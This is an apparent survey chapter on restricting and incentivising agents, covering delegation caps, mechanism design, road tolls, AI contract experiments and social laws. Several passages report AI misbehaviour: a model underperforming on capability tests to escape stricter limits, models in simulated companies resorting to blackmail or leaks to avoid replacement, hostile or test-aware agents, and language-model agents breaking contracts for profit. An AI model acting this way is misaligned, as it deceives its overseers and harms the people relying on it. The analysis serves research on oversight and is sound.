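A governor that keeps the final decision may also have less control than it seems to. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026), a paper on AI decision support, draws on the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole's distinction between formal authority, the right to decide, and real authority, which goes to whoever controls the information. A manager who picks one of three options that an AI system has drawn up has formal authority but may have little real authority.

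### When a simple cap is not enough

The result requires θ to vary continuously. If θ can only be 0 or 1, the governor should permit exactly those two budgets. An agent with a bias of 0.2 would like 0.2 or 1.2, so it picks the nearest permitted budget, which is always the one the governor wants. The same two budgets work for any bias below 1/2, so an agent with closer goals needs no extra freedom in this case. The governor forbids almost every action and still uses everything the agent knows, which is another reason not to rely on the degree of restriction alone.

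Alonso and Matouschek (2008), in *Optimal delegation*, study the problem for more general preferences and find that a single permitted interval is best when the agent's preferences are close enough to the principal's. One of their applications is the regulation of a monopolist with private information.

A constant bias is also a strong assumption. In the market with an unknown cost, each firm makes 9 units more than the governor would like when the cost is 12, but only 5 more when it is 60. *Random Cap* (2026) finds that the governor should draw the cap at random to guarantee itself a payoff even in the least favourable case. According to the paper, this rule may fail if the bias varies with θ, and the governor may then have to randomise a lower limit as well.

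### Agents whose bias the governor does not know

Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, apply the theory to AI agents. The cap could be a spending limit or a limit on which tools an agent may use. Users don't know exactly what goals training has given an agent, so they have to set the cap without knowing b. If b has mean m and variance v, the best cap is

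1 − √(m² + v),

provided that no possible value of b is above this number. Uncertainty therefore calls for a tighter cap. If b is 0.1 or 0.3 with equal probability, the best cap is about 0.776 instead of 0.8, and the expected loss is 0.033. A governor who could see b each time would lose 0.031 on average, so the missing knowledge costs little in this case.

The governor can't improve on a single cap by asking agents about their bias, because every agent would give whichever answer gets it the loosest cap. Bergemann and colleagues prove that no menu of permitted sets does better. *Optimal Delegation Under Unknown Bias* reaches a similar result for any distribution of preferences and any number of agents, if the principal's utility is sufficiently concave (roughly, if large errors are much worse than small ones).

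Tests of ability can be more useful, because an agent can hide a skill but can't fake one. If more capable agents are less biased, the governor can raise the cap with the test score and do as well as if it knew each agent's ability and bias. If more capable agents are more biased, the governor would like to lower the cap as scores rise, but a capable agent would then fail the test on purpose. Bergemann and colleagues show that in that case the governor can do no better than to set one cap for everyone. Leading AI companies attach stricter safety requirements to more capable models, which gives a model a reason to underperform on tests if its goals would be easier to pursue with fewer limits.

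A cap protects the governor only from agents that want too much. *Friend or Foe* (2025) considers an AI system that may want to harm the person who relies on it. Such an agent would exploit a missing floor as readily as a missing cap. In the budget model, if the agent shares the governor's goal with a probability of 90% and otherwise picks the permitted budget farthest from θ, the best permitted interval centred on 1/2 runs from about 0.24 to 0.76, and the expected loss is about 0.036. Leaving the agent some choice is worthwhile if the probability that it is hostile is below one half.

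If a governor can't judge the agent but a monitor can, the governor may let the monitor choose which actions to permit. But the monitor may also be biased. In an example from Bergemann and colleagues, the monitor wants 0.1 more than the governor does, and the agent wants either the same amount as the governor or 0.3 more. If the monitor can only let the agent act freely or impose a budget of 1/2, it lets the agent act freely in both cases, and the governor loses 0 if the agent is unbiased and 0.09 if it is biased. If the monitor can permit any set of actions, these losses become about 0.003 and 0.063. The extra power therefore helps the governor only if the probability that the agent is biased is above about 9%.

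### Several agents

In these models, an agent's bias doesn't depend on what other agents do, but in the market it does. When the cost is 12, each firm makes 36 units instead of 27 because it ignores the effect of its output on its rival's profit. If the governor caps only firm 1 at 27 units, firm 2 raises its output to 40.5, so its excess over 27 grows from 9 units to 13.5. A governor who estimated each firm's bias separately and set the caps one at a time would find that each cap changed the other firm's bias.

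Many AI agents also act on behalf of a user, so a restriction on the agent can change what the user tells it. *When Is Delegated Play Truthful?* (2026) proves that a guardrail on such an agent cannot have all three of these properties:

- It is binding, meaning that it blocks the action that would be best for an honest user.
- It leaves users no reason to misreport what they want.
- It keeps the best action reachable through some report.

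For example, a platform might let shopping agents spend more than $500 only on urgent orders. A user who wants an ordinary item for $600 then has a reason to call it urgent. If the platform closes this loophole, the user no longer gains anything by lying, but also can't buy the item.

### AI systems as principal-agent problems

Many AI systems have a supervisor agent that splits a task among other agents and combines their results. In the position paper *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (January 2026), Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar argue that researchers should analyse these systems with the economic theory of principals and agents.

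Their argument has two parts. The first is that each agent has private information, including instructions, tools and intermediate reasoning that the supervisor doesn't automatically see. Showing the supervisor everything would be expensive and might exceed the amount of text a language model can process at once. It would also defeat the purpose of delegating the work.

The second part is that the agents' goals may differ from the supervisor's. Rauba and colleagues rely on experiments in which language models schemed, meaning they secretly pursued goals nobody had given them. In simulated companies, for example, models from several developers resorted to blackmail or leaked secrets when this was the only way to avoid replacement or achieve their goals.

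They then describe scheming in economic terms. When an agent secretly works against its principal, that is moral hazard, like an employee slacking off when nobody is watching. When an agent hides its goals until it is trusted, that is adverse selection, like a seller concealing a used car's defects.

The case for private information is strong, but private information alone does no harm. In the budget model, an unbiased agent causes the governor no loss, however much more it knows. The argument therefore depends on conflicting goals, and most of the evidence for such conflict comes from simulations in which models deceive people, not a supervisor agent. Rauba and colleagues call their extension to supervisor agents forward-looking. They could have relied on more ordinary conflicts, such as those between the retailer's inventory and cash agents or between marketplace agents whose owners compete.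 The economic theory applies to both of these conflicts even if no model schemes.

Rauba and colleagues answer three objections, one of which is that nobody knows how to design rules and incentives that work for AI agents. They reply that mechanism design offers two approaches, limiting the possible outcomes and rewarding the desired actions. But they don't show that either approach works on language models, and they leave the design of such mechanisms to future research.

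Another objection is that better technology could let a supervisor observe everything. The reply is that a supervisor with full access to a model's internal computations might still be unable to read its intentions from them, and that monitoring will always use some resources. However, unlike an employer, the governor of a software agent can run copies of the agent on test cases where the governor already knows the right answer. This lets the governor estimate the agent's bias directly, unless the agent recognises the tests.

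The third objection is that economic models assume agents consistently maximise something, which even people often don't do. Rauba and colleagues reply that this assumption fits language models better than people, because developers train the models to optimise an objective. But training a model on an objective doesn't guarantee that it will pursue a stable goal. In the route-choice experiment with GPT-4o, changing how the prompt presented earlier rounds switched most agents from avoiding the link to using it. If a prompt's format can change an agent's apparent bias this much, a cap that suits the agent may stop suiting it when the prompt is edited.

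## Changing payoffs with payments and tolls

In the market where only the firms know whether a unit costs 12 or 60, the best cap achieves an average joint profit of 1,858. A governor who knew the cost could achieve 1,908. A governor who can charge the firms money can close this gap without ever learning the cost. Each unit that firm 1 makes lowers the price by 1, which costs firm 2 an amount equal to firm 2's own output. Suppose the governor charges firm 1 exactly that much, q₂ for every unit, and charges firm 2 q₁ for every unit. If the cost is 12, firm 1 earns

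q₁ · (108 − q₁ − q₂) − q₁q₂,

which is highest when q₁ + q₂ = 54. Firm 2's best response satisfies the same equation, so total output is 54, the monopoly output. If the cost is 60, the same charge leads to a total of 30, which is again the best possible.

The firms have reason to object to the charge. When the cost is 12 and each makes 27 units, each pays 729 and keeps 729, compared with 1,296 without a governor. The governor could refund the money, but a refund works only if a firm can't change it through its own output. If each firm received half the revenue, it would get back exactly what it had paid, so the charge would have no effect and both firms would go back to making 36 units. With a fixed refund of 477 per firm, the governor breaks even on average and each firm ends up with an average of 954, compared with 848 without a governor.

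### Mechanisms and honest reports

Economists call the design of such rules mechanism design. A mechanism is a rule that turns the agents' choices or reports into an outcome and payments. Game theorists usually take the rules as given and work out how self-interested agents will play, whereas mechanism designers start from the outcome the governor wants and look for rules that will lead self-interested agents to it.

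In a direct mechanism, agents only report their private information, such as what an item is worth to them. The mechanism is incentive compatible if no agent gains by misreporting. In the strongest version, honesty is a dominant action, meaning it is best whatever the others report. In a weaker version, it is best provided the others are honest too.

According to the revelation principle, any outcome that a governor can reach in an equilibrium of some mechanism is also the outcome of a direct mechanism in which honesty is an equilibrium. For example, in an auction where the highest bidder wins and pays its own bid, two bidders whose values are equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100 each bid half their value in equilibrium. The governor could instead ask the bidders for their values and run the same auction with half of each reported value as the bid. A bidder who lied would only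 replace its best bid with a worse one. The governor can do the same for any mechanism by playing each agent's equilibrium strategy on its behalf.

The principle saves theorists work because if no honest mechanism achieves a goal, no other procedure will either. But the governor has to keep its word about how it will use the reports. The treasury in the previous section could not use such a mechanism, because it would cut the agency's budget as soon as it learned the right figure.

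### An auction in which honesty is best

The best-known incentive-compatible mechanism is named after William Vickrey, Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves, who developed it between 1961 and 1973. Suppose a platform has two identical slots on a computing cluster and three agents want one each. A slot is worth 10 to agent A, 7 to agent B and 4 to agent C. The platform asks each agent for its value and then does two things:

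1. It allocates the slots so that the total reported value is as high as possible.
2. It charges each agent the loss that its presence causes the others. This is the highest total the others could have had without it, minus the total they have now.

A and B win the slots. Without A, the slots would have gone to B and C, who would have had 11 between them. With A present, B has 7 and C has nothing, so A pays 11 − 7 = 4. Without B, A and C would have had 14 between them, and they now have 10, so B also pays 4. C pays nothing, because A and B have 17 with or without C.

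B's report affects whether B wins but not what B pays. Any report above 4 gets B the slot for 4, a gain of 3, and a report below 4 forfeits that gain. C could win by reporting more than 7, but would then displace B and pay 7 for a slot worth 4 to C.

The general argument is almost as short. If the platform picks allocation d, agent i's payoff is

(i's true value of d) + (the others' reported value of d) − (the best total for the others without i).

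The last term doesn't depend on i's report. The other two add up to the total that the platform maximises when i is honest. An honest report therefore makes the platform choose the allocation that is best for i.

### What payments cannot achieve

Honesty is much harder to secure without payments. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite showed this independently in the 1970s for rules that pick one outcome from agents' rankings without using chance. If at least three outcomes can win and agents may rank them in any order, such a rule can ensure that no agent ever gains by lying only if it is a dictatorship, meaning that it always picks the same agent's favourite.

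The three drivers who ranked a toll, a road closure and no change could each vote for one option, with a tie meaning no change. If all vote honestly, every option gets one vote and nothing changes, which is the worst result for the driver who ranks the toll first and the closure second. That driver can do better by voting for the closure, which then wins by two votes to one. The theorem doesn't apply to the auction because the preferences of the auction's agents are restricted. All of them would rather pay less, and none cares who else gets a slot.

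Roger Myerson and Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that payments have limits of their own. A seller has an item that a buyer may want, and each knows only its own value. If the ranges of possible values overlap, no mechanism can have all of these properties:

- The two trade whenever the buyer values the item more.
- Neither expects to lose by taking part.
- Nobody else has to add money.

Under the auction's payment rule, a seller who values a slot at 4 and a buyer who values it at 7 trade, but the buyer pays 4 and the seller receives 7, so the platform has to add 3. If both values are equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the best mechanism without a subsidy achieves about 84% of the possible gains from trade. A platform that sets a price of 1/2 and lets each side accept or refuse achieves 75%. AI agents that bargain directly also face this problem. *Evaluating Rational Contracting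 in Natural Language* (Sajja et al., 2026) notes that self-interested negotiators with private information generally can't reach fully efficient agreements, because they have reasons to withhold what they know.

In the slot auction, the platform has the opposite problem, a surplus of 8. A commercial platform can keep it. But if the three agents jointly own the cluster and share the revenue equally, C has a reason to lie. By reporting 6.9 instead of 4, C raises the price for A and B and increases its share of the revenue from 2.67 to 4.60.

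Agents can also work together against the mechanism. If A and B each give C a payment of 1 to report a value of zero, the platform charges them nothing for their slots, and all three agents are better off. A single agent with two accounts can do something similar. Suppose agent D values a pair of slots at 10, agent E values the same pair at 6, and neither has any use for a single slot. If both report honestly, the platform gives the pair to D. But if E opens two accounts and reports from each that one slot is worth 10, the platform gives both slots to E. It also charges E nothing, because removing either account would leave the others no better off.

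These schemes can also require a lot of information and computation. When agents want combinations of goods, each has to report a value for every combination. *K-Implementation* (Monderer and Tennenholtz, 2004) points out that this means 2^m numbers for m goods, or about a million for 20 goods. Finding the best allocation is then NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it quickly in every case. A platform can use a roughly optimal allocation instead, but agents may then gain by misreporting their values, because the argument for honesty relies on finding the exact maximum.

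### Whether language models see that honesty pays

A proof that honesty is the best strategy is useful only if the agents are honest in practice. Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026), in *Engineering Simplicity*, had language models bid in second-price auctions, in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. A second-price auction is the same mechanism with a single slot. Each auction had three bidders, who valued the item at between $0 and $49.

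Four older models bid too little, by an average of $0.50 to $5.30. The bidding plans of one, GPT-4o, seemed to depend little on the payment rule, although bidding below value makes sense only when the winner pays its own bid. GPT-4o stated a plan to bid below its value in 66% of cases under that rule, 68% when the winner paid the second-highest bid, and 60% when the winner paid the third-highest.

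The models' average shortfall fell to between $0.10 and $1.20 when the price rose step by step and they only had to decide whether to stay in, although the outcome for honest bidders is the same in both formats. Explaining that a bid determines whether an agent wins, not what it pays, reduced the average error in the sealed auction from $3.20 to $1.95.

More capable models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 5, were off by an average of three cents. But when the prompt described the payment as a "price to win" set by the other bids, Claude Sonnet 5's average error rose from zero to $8.70. In many of these cases, it correctly derived the best strategy for a different auction, in which winners pay their own bids. GPT-5 was unaffected. A governor who relies on an incentive-compatible mechanism should therefore test both the rules and its description of them.

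### Promises that cost nothing

Some governors can't run an auction or charge anyone. Monderer and Tennenholtz study a party that can influence a game only by promising payments for particular outcomes. It can't forbid actions or change the rules, but the agents trust it to pay. The paper calls this method k-implementation, where k is the most the party will actually have to pay.

In their example, two agents each choose between a fast and a slow service provider. An agent that has a provider to itself earns 6 from the fast one or 4 from the slow one. If both choose the same provider, each earns half as much.

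| | Agent 2: fast | Agent 2: slow |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1: fast | 3, 3 | 6, 4 |
| Agent 1: slow | 4, 6 | 2, 2 |

The agents earn the most in total if they choose different providers, and either way of splitting up is an equilibrium. But they have no rule for deciding who takes the fast one. There is also an equilibrium in which each agent picks the fast provider with probability 4/5. They then choose the same provider 68% of the time, and their combined earnings average 7.2 instead of 10.

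The governor now promises agent 1 a payment of 10 if both choose the fast provider, and promises agent 2 a payment of 10 if both choose the slow one.

| | Agent 2: fast | Agent 2: slow |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1: fast | 13, 3 | 6, 4 |
| Agent 1: slow | 4, 6 | 2, 12 |

Agent 1 now does better with the fast provider, and agent 2 with the slow one, whatever the other agent does. So they choose different providers, and the governor pays nothing.

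The example leaves out that promises this large give the agents a reason to collide on purpose. If both choose the fast provider, they receive 16 between them, which they could agree to share. Promises of 2 and 5 are enough to make the same choices dominant, and a collision then brings the agents at most 9 in total, so they have no reason to arrange one.

Monderer and Tennenholtz prove that the cost of securing a particular joint action z is

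k(z) = Σ maxₓ [rᵢ(x, z₋ᵢ) − rᵢ(z)],

the sum of what each agent could gain by deviating from z alone. The cost is zero exactly when z is already an equilibrium. Such promises therefore solve a problem that restrictions leave open, because the governor can choose which of several equilibria the agents will play.

Keeping agents at an outcome that is not an equilibrium costs money. In the two-firm market with a cost of 12, a firm whose rival makes 27 units earns 1,458 by making 27 and 1,640.25 by making 40.5. Keeping both firms at 27 therefore costs 2 × 182.25 = 364.5, but raises their joint profit by only 324. If the governor has the power to impose a cap, it can keep both firms at 27 without paying them.

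The method has other limits. If the governor would accept any of several outcomes, finding the cheapest promises is NP-hard. Private information can also make the task impossible. Suppose an agent should choose one action in some situations and another in the rest, but prefers the wrong one each time. If only the agent knows which situation it is in, the governor can't vary its promises to match, and no single set of promises makes the agent choose correctly in both cases.

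### A toll on Pigou's roads

Road tolls are the best-studied use of payments to steer many agents at once. In Pigou's example, a wide road always takes an hour, and a narrow road takes x hours when a fraction x of drivers use it. Without a toll, all drivers take the narrow road and need an hour, although the average would be 45 minutes if half took the wide one. Suppose the narrow road has a toll that every driver considers equivalent to an extra half hour of travel. Drivers then compare x + 1/2 with 1, so they use the narrow road until x = 1/2, which minimizes the average travel time. Closing either road would leave every trip at an hour, while a lottery that admits each driver to the narrow road with probability 1/2 would do as well as the toll on average.

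The toll equals the delay that a driver causes to others. If f drivers use a road with travel time ℓ(f), one more driver adds ℓ′(f) to each of their trips, so the marginal-cost toll is

τ(f) = f · ℓ′(f).

The toll on the narrow road is x, or 1/2 at the best split. This toll applies the same principle as the auction payments and the charge on the two firms. Brown and Marden (2019) recall in *Can Taxes Improve Congestion on All Networks?* the classical result that these tolls produce the best routing on any network if all drivers weigh time against money in the same way. To set the toll on one road, the authority needs to know only that road's traffic and how its travel time changes with traffic.

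The toll alone leaves drivers no better off. Those on the narrow road spend half an hour and pay a toll worth another half hour, and those on the wide road spend a full hour. The benefit is the revenue, worth a quarter of an hour per driver. If the authority returns it equally to everyone, including those on the wide road, each driver ends up with the equivalent of a 45-minute trip. With thousands of drivers, no one can noticeably change the refund by switching roads, so the problem with refunding two firms does not arise.

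Tolls compare less well with closures if the money is not returned to drivers. In *How Much Can Taxes Help Selfish Routing?*, Cole, Dodis and Roughgarden (2005) count tolls as a cost to drivers. For travel times of the form ax + b, they find that marginal-cost tolls then bring no improvement, and that no tolls can do better than removing roads. In Braess' network with one unit of traffic, marginal-cost tolls keep everyone off the link, but each driver spends 1.5 hours on the road and pays a toll worth half an hour. The total is 2 hours, the same as without a governor. Closing the link also results in a 1.5-hour drive, but with no toll.

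A toll of half an hour on the link alone works as well as closing it. Nobody takes the link, so nobody pays, much like the promises to the two agents above. The marginal-cost formula never produces this toll, because the link's travel time doesn't depend on its traffic. Oesterle points out that the formula can keep drivers off the link only by charging them on the roads to and from it.

Instead of tolling a road or closing it, authorities can also limit how much traffic it may carry. *Improving the Price of Anarchy for Selfish Routing via Coordination Mechanisms* (2012) studies such limits, of which a closure is the extreme case. On Pigou's roads, limiting the narrow road to half the traffic gives the best split without any payments.

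### Drivers who value time and money differently

So far, every driver has valued time equally. Suppose instead that half of them value an hour at $20 and half at $10. If Pigou's narrow road has a toll of $7.50, the first group takes it and the second takes the wide road, because the half hour saved is worth $10 to the first group and only $5 to the second. The average cost of travel time is then $10 per driver. Under the lottery it is $11.25, because some of the drivers who value an hour at $20 end up on the slow road.

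Whether this is an advantage depends on why some drivers will pay more than others, which can't be inferred from their choices. Drivers who would pay $20 may need the fast road more, or they may be richer, so a dollar means less to them.

Differences between drivers can also make a well-designed toll harmful. Brown and Marden take Braess' network with two units of traffic and add a bypass that always takes 3 hours. Without tolls, half the drivers go north and half go south, each trip takes 2 hours, and total travel time is 4. Suppose the authority introduces marginal-cost tolls, but one unit of traffic ignores them. These drivers take the link route, which uses both congested roads. For the other drivers, the toll makes the northern and southern routes as unattractive as a 3-hour trip, so they may as well take the bypass. If they do, total travel time rises to 5.

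In this version the drivers who dislike tolls are indifferent, so the original pattern is still an equilibrium. The harm doesn't depend on their indifference. If the bypass takes 2.9 hours, these drivers strictly prefer it, and the total rises to 4.9.

Brown and Marden prove that other toll formulas have the same problem. If a rule sets each road's toll using only that road's own characteristics and traffic, and it improves the worst case over all networks, then it makes traffic worse on at least one network for some mix of drivers. The proof assumes that some drivers may be almost indifferent to money. But on networks of parallel roads, such as Pigou's, suitably scaled marginal-cost tolls never make traffic worse.

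An authority with better information can avoid the problem. In *Pricing Network Edges for Heterogeneous Selfish Users*, Cole, Dodis and Roughgarden show that if all drivers travel between the same two places, the right tolls exist even when drivers differ in how much they mind paying. But to calculate those tolls, the authority has to know how much the drivers mind paying, as well as the network and the amount of traffic.

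### Closing roads compared with charging for them

Oesterle compared closures and tolls in a traffic simulation. The tolls came from Δ-tolling, a method that Guni Sharon and colleagues published in 2017. It measures how much longer a road takes than when it is empty and updates the toll at each step:

new toll = R · d · (current time − empty time) + (1 − R) · old toll.

Here d is the exponent that determines how steeply travel time grows with traffic, and R sets how quickly the toll reacts. For travel times of the form a + b(f/c)^d, the marginal-cost toll is exactly d · (current time − empty time).

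The main test used the 59-junction random network from the earlier closure experiment. Tolls cut average travel time there by about 3%, as much as closing one road, but they favored drivers who were less bothered by paying. Oesterle gave the drivers different "values of money", from 0 for those who ignored tolls to 5 for those who minded them most. These values had practically no effect on trips with no governor or with a closure. Under tolls, each additional point lengthened a trip by about 0.74 time steps, so drivers at 5 took about 3.7 steps longer than drivers at 0, compared with an average trip of about 17 steps.

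On a family of networks built from Braess' paradox, closures beat tolls by a few percentage points. The link between travel time and attitudes to money was less consistent there, with drivers who minded paying having longer trips on some routes and shorter ones on others. Tolls did much worse when Oesterle counted them as part of the cost of travel.

These results show that closures can match tolls, but the choice of networks favours closures. Oesterle chose the random network because a closure helped there, and the Braess networks are designed so that a closure helps. The networks weren't chosen for how well tolls would do on them, but the selection left out all networks like Pigou's, where tolls help and closures don't. A fair test would use networks chosen without regard to how well either method works on them.

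The fairness result also depends on the assumption that drivers differ only in how much they mind paying, and that an hour's delay is equally bad for all of them. The simulation therefore rules out the main benefit of a toll, which is that drivers in a hurry can buy a faster trip. A driver who strongly minds paying may also prefer a longer trip without a toll to a shorter one with a toll, so travel time alone doesn't show who is worse off.

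Counting tolls as a loss assumes that nobody gets the money. An equal refund to all drivers would remove most of that loss and leave those who pay the least in tolls with a net gain. Oesterle argues more convincingly that subsidies have to be funded and that people react very differently to the same payment. Both points matter most for a governor who can't collect money, or who doesn't know the agents well enough to return it fairly.

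### Taxes set by learning programs

A governor who doesn't know how agents will respond can try to learn the right payments by experiment. Income tax is the standard test case, because the best rate depends on the response. In a formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez, the best marginal rate at a given income is

(1 − G) / (1 − G + a · e),

where G is the weight the governor gives to people above that income, a describes how quickly incomes thin out there, and e measures how strongly earnings react to the tax. With G = 0 and a = 2, the best rate is 67% if e is 0.25 and 50% if e is 0.5. The response e can itself change when the tax does.

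*The AI Economist* (2022) was an early attempt to learn tax policy in simulation. It used reinforcement learning to train both the workers and the planner that taxed them, and its taxes did better than fixed schedules. *LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025) used language models for both the workers and the planner. Up to 100 simulated workers, with incomes and occupations modelled on US census data, decided how many hours to work. The planner adjusted the tax rates and observed the results.

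The planner achieved 90% of the best possible welfare when it waited 128 steps between tax changes for the workers to adapt, but 62% when it changed taxes every 8 steps. In a simulation with the seven US tax brackets, its schedule raised welfare by 93% over the actual US rates. The paper's experiments don't support its abstract's claim that the planner's taxes improve on Saez's approach. A search for better rates, starting from the planner's schedule, raised welfare by 114% over the US rates, and Saez's method also beat the planner in a simpler test with three brackets.

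The percentages mean little outside the simulation. The welfare measure gives more weight to workers with lower incomes and subtracts a large penalty whenever a language model simulating a worker outputs that the worker is dissatisfied with its taxes. Real workers might react differently to the same taxes.

### Contracts between AI agents

Agents can also arrange payments among themselves. In the market where each firm makes either 27 or 36 units, suppose the firms sign a contract that if one makes 36 and the other makes 27, the one making 36 pays the other 200. A firm whose rival makes 27 now earns 1,458 by making 27 and 1,420 by making 36. If the rival makes 36, the firm earns 1,415 by making 27 and 1,296 by making 36. Both firms therefore make 27, and neither has to pay the 200.

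*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested such contracts on six language models in four social dilemmas. The researchers told each model to maximise its own points. Without help, the models averaged 0.07 on a scale from 0 (everyone acts selfishly) to 1 (everyone cooperates). They then compared four kinds of help.

| Mechanism | Average score |
|---|---|
| Agents propose, vote on and accept contracts with payments | 0.80 |
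| Agents may let a mediator with a published plan choose for them | 0.70 |
| The same agents play repeatedly | 0.59 |
| Agents change partners but see their past actions | 0.23 to 0.32 |

In theory, nearly all of these mechanisms can sustain full cooperation among rational agents, so the differences reflect how well the models used them. Contracts helped some models more than others. One version of Gemini 3 Flash averaged 1.14, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated without payments, while GPT-4o averaged 0.45.

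A governor doesn't always want to resolve a social dilemma. The contract between the two firms is a cartel, and a governor acting for the buyers would want to make it unenforceable.

Contracts also depend on enforcement. In CoopEval, payments were automatic. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) studied agreements ranging from contracts that compile to computer code to contracts in ordinary language that somebody has to interpret. It found that contracts the agents negotiated themselves could improve cooperation more than ordinary trading did.

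Sajja and colleagues simulated a customer and a supplier who negotiate a catering contract in plain language, then choose whether to honor it over several weeks as prices change and food spoils. In one very uncertain version, only three of nine pairs of models agreed on contracts that benefited both sides. Depending on the model and the setting, agents broke their contracts for extra profit in 16% to 90% of episodes, even when the terms were easy to meet. Telling agents not to break contracts, or giving them institutional incentives to comply, reduced the rate to between 2.8% and 13.1%, but the agents then earned significantly less.

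## Rules that agents can choose to break

The agents who negotiated catering contracts could break them, and often did. A firm on a platform that caps output in software can't exceed the cap, because the platform rejects any order above it. Multi-agent systems researchers call this regimentation, which means making a violation impossible. A norm is a rule that agents can break, so a governor who relies on norms has to give agents a reason to comply. In *The Norm Implementation Problem in Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, Grossi, Gabbay and van der Torre treat the choice between regimentation and norms as part of the wider problem of how a designer gets agents to follow the rules at all.

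### Why a designer may leave a rule breakable

A railway can install gates that open only for a valid ticket, or leave its platforms open and send inspectors to fine people who travel without one. Gates stop fare dodgers, but they make everyone else queue. Many rules can't be enforced by making violations impossible. An online marketplace can reject a bid above a limit, but it can't tell in advance whether a seller will send the goods.

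Some violations are useful, even where a governor could block them all. Dignum and Dignum argue that a norm matters most when people decide to break it. Few people would blame a driver for speeding to hospital with a partner in labour, but a device that limits the car's speed would prevent the driver from doing so. A designer could add exceptions, but would have to foresee every such case and find a way for the car to recognise it. If the speed limit is instead enforced by law, a court can judge an unforeseen case afterwards.

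A rule can also be wrong or incomplete. *Governance in Adaptive Normative Multiagent Systems for the Internet of Smart Things* (Viana, Caetano et al., 2018) describes three self-driving cars that reach a Brazilian crossroads without signs at the same moment. None of them can move if all three obey the rules. Each car must give way to any car on its right, and a car turning left must also give way to oncoming traffic. The pink car must therefore wait for the yellow one on its right, the yellow car must wait for the red one on its right, and the red car must wait for the pink one because it is turning left across the pink car's path.

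In the scenario, the yellow car ignores the rules and drives on, and the other two let it pass. But Viana and colleagues define the yellow car to violate every norm, so it would also ignore the right of way at crossings where the rule works and a violation could cause a crash.

### Social laws

The first formal work on rules for artificial agents assumed that everyone would obey. Shoham and Tennenholtz (1995), in *On social laws for artificial agent societies*, had in mind a planned building at Stanford with about 100 mobile robots, which members of the department would program separately. No programmer could anticipate every encounter between the robots, and robots that negotiated whenever they met might have to do so at every step. A social law is a set of rules that the designer fixes in advance, such as "keep to the right". Each programmer obeys the law and can count on the others to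 do the same.

The main example has robots moving on an n-by-n grid. At each step, a robot moves to a neighbouring square or stays where it is. Robots receive new destinations at random times, and two robots collide if they are on the same square.

One possible law requires all robots to move constantly along a single winding loop through every square. They never collide and don't need sensors, but on a 100-by-100 grid, a robot needs 9,999 steps to reach the square just behind it. Programmers also can't decide how their robots move.

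A better law works only if robots can detect others on neighbouring squares. Under this law, a network of one-way streets covers the grid, with rows running alternately right and left and columns alternately up and down. At junctions, the robot that arrives first goes first. Robots may turn only a small, fixed number of times before they leave the streets, and they must cross the blocks between the streets in a prescribed pattern.

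Shoham and Tennenholtz prove that this law prevents collisions. If there are few robots relative to the size of the grid, a trip that would take t steps on an empty grid takes at most about t + 2n steps, so a trip of n steps takes at most about three times as long as it would alone. Robots with several errands can still choose the order of their errands.

Like a shield, a social law has to work for every combination of permitted actions, so the designer doesn't need to predict which actions the agents will choose.

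### The formal problem

In Shoham and Tennenholtz's general model, a social law is a list of constraints, each of which forbids an action in every state where a given condition holds. The law also affects the possible outcomes of the actions it permits. For example, a left turn may end in a collision if there are no traffic rules, but suitable rules prevent this.

The designer chooses a set of focal states, which are the situations that agents may start from or want to reach. A law is useful if an agent always has a legal plan that will take it from any focal state to any other, whatever the other agents legally do. If the law is too loose, other agents can ruin the plan, and if it is too strict, it forbids actions the agent needs.

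Finding a useful law, or showing that none exists, is NP-complete in the number of states, so no known method is fast in every case. The proof turns a standard logic puzzle into a search for a law. The puzzle is to find truth values that satisfy every condition on a list. One condition might be "x is true, or y is true, or z is false". In the translation, an agent has to get past each condition in turn, and the action "x is true" takes it forward only if the law forbids the action "x is false". A useful law therefore gives a solution to the puzzle.

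A slow search may be acceptable, since the designer needs to run it only once, before the system starts. The problem also becomes tractable if, for example, few actions and rules matter in each state, the number of focal states is fixed, and agents can reach their goals by short plans with a predictable course.

### Minimal and simple laws

A system can have many useful laws. *Choosing social laws for multi-agent systems* (Fitoussi and Tennenholtz, 2000) proposes two ways to choose among them. A law is minimal if no other useful law forbids only part of what it forbids. A law is simpler than another if it draws fewer distinctions between situations, so agents need to observe less to obey it.

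They compare two laws for vehicles that move between stations on a circular track. Each vehicle can see two stations ahead and two behind. The simple law makes every vehicle move clockwise at every step. Under the minimal law, a vehicle may always move clockwise, but it has two other options:

- It may stay where it is unless another vehicle is at the station directly behind it.
- It may reverse if the two stations behind it are both free.

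If the designer relaxed either condition, a vehicle moving clockwise could hit the one in front. The designer would then have to forbid some clockwise moves, so the new law would not just be a looser version of the old one. By symmetry, the same law with the directions swapped is also minimal, so minimality alone doesn't determine which law the designer should pick.

Only a vehicle with working sensors can use the extra options of the minimal law. One with broken sensors can't tell when it may stay or reverse, so it has to move clockwise at every step to be sure of obeying the law, as it would under the simple law. Fitoussi and Tennenholtz make a similar point about overtaking on a country road. A rule that allows overtaking only when no car is coming gives drivers more freedom than a ban, but they have to be able to see oncoming cars, which is harder at night.

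Both kinds of law are hard to find. It is NP-hard to decide whether the designer can lift a ban and keep the law useful. In the smart home, the governor could restore bans one by one by adding up expected costs, but here the designer must check whether every agent would still have a plan that works against everything the others could then do. It is also NP-hard to decide whether a system has a useful law that permits the same actions in every state.

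Lifting a ban can harm agents even if each of them still has a safe choice. Suppose two agents each choose a or b, and both succeed unless agent 1 plays b while agent 2 plays a. If a law restricts agent 1 to a, agent 2 can safely play either action. Without the law, a is still safe for agent 1 and b is still safe for agent 2. But if agent 2's programmer relied on the law and built the agent to play a, it may now fail because agent 1 can play b.

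### When agents decide whether to comply

On the circular track, a vehicle may move into an occupied station because the law requires the vehicle already there to leave. If that vehicle stays, the law-abiding vehicle behind hits it. Shoham and Tennenholtz listed the effect of rogue agents among the problems they had not solved.

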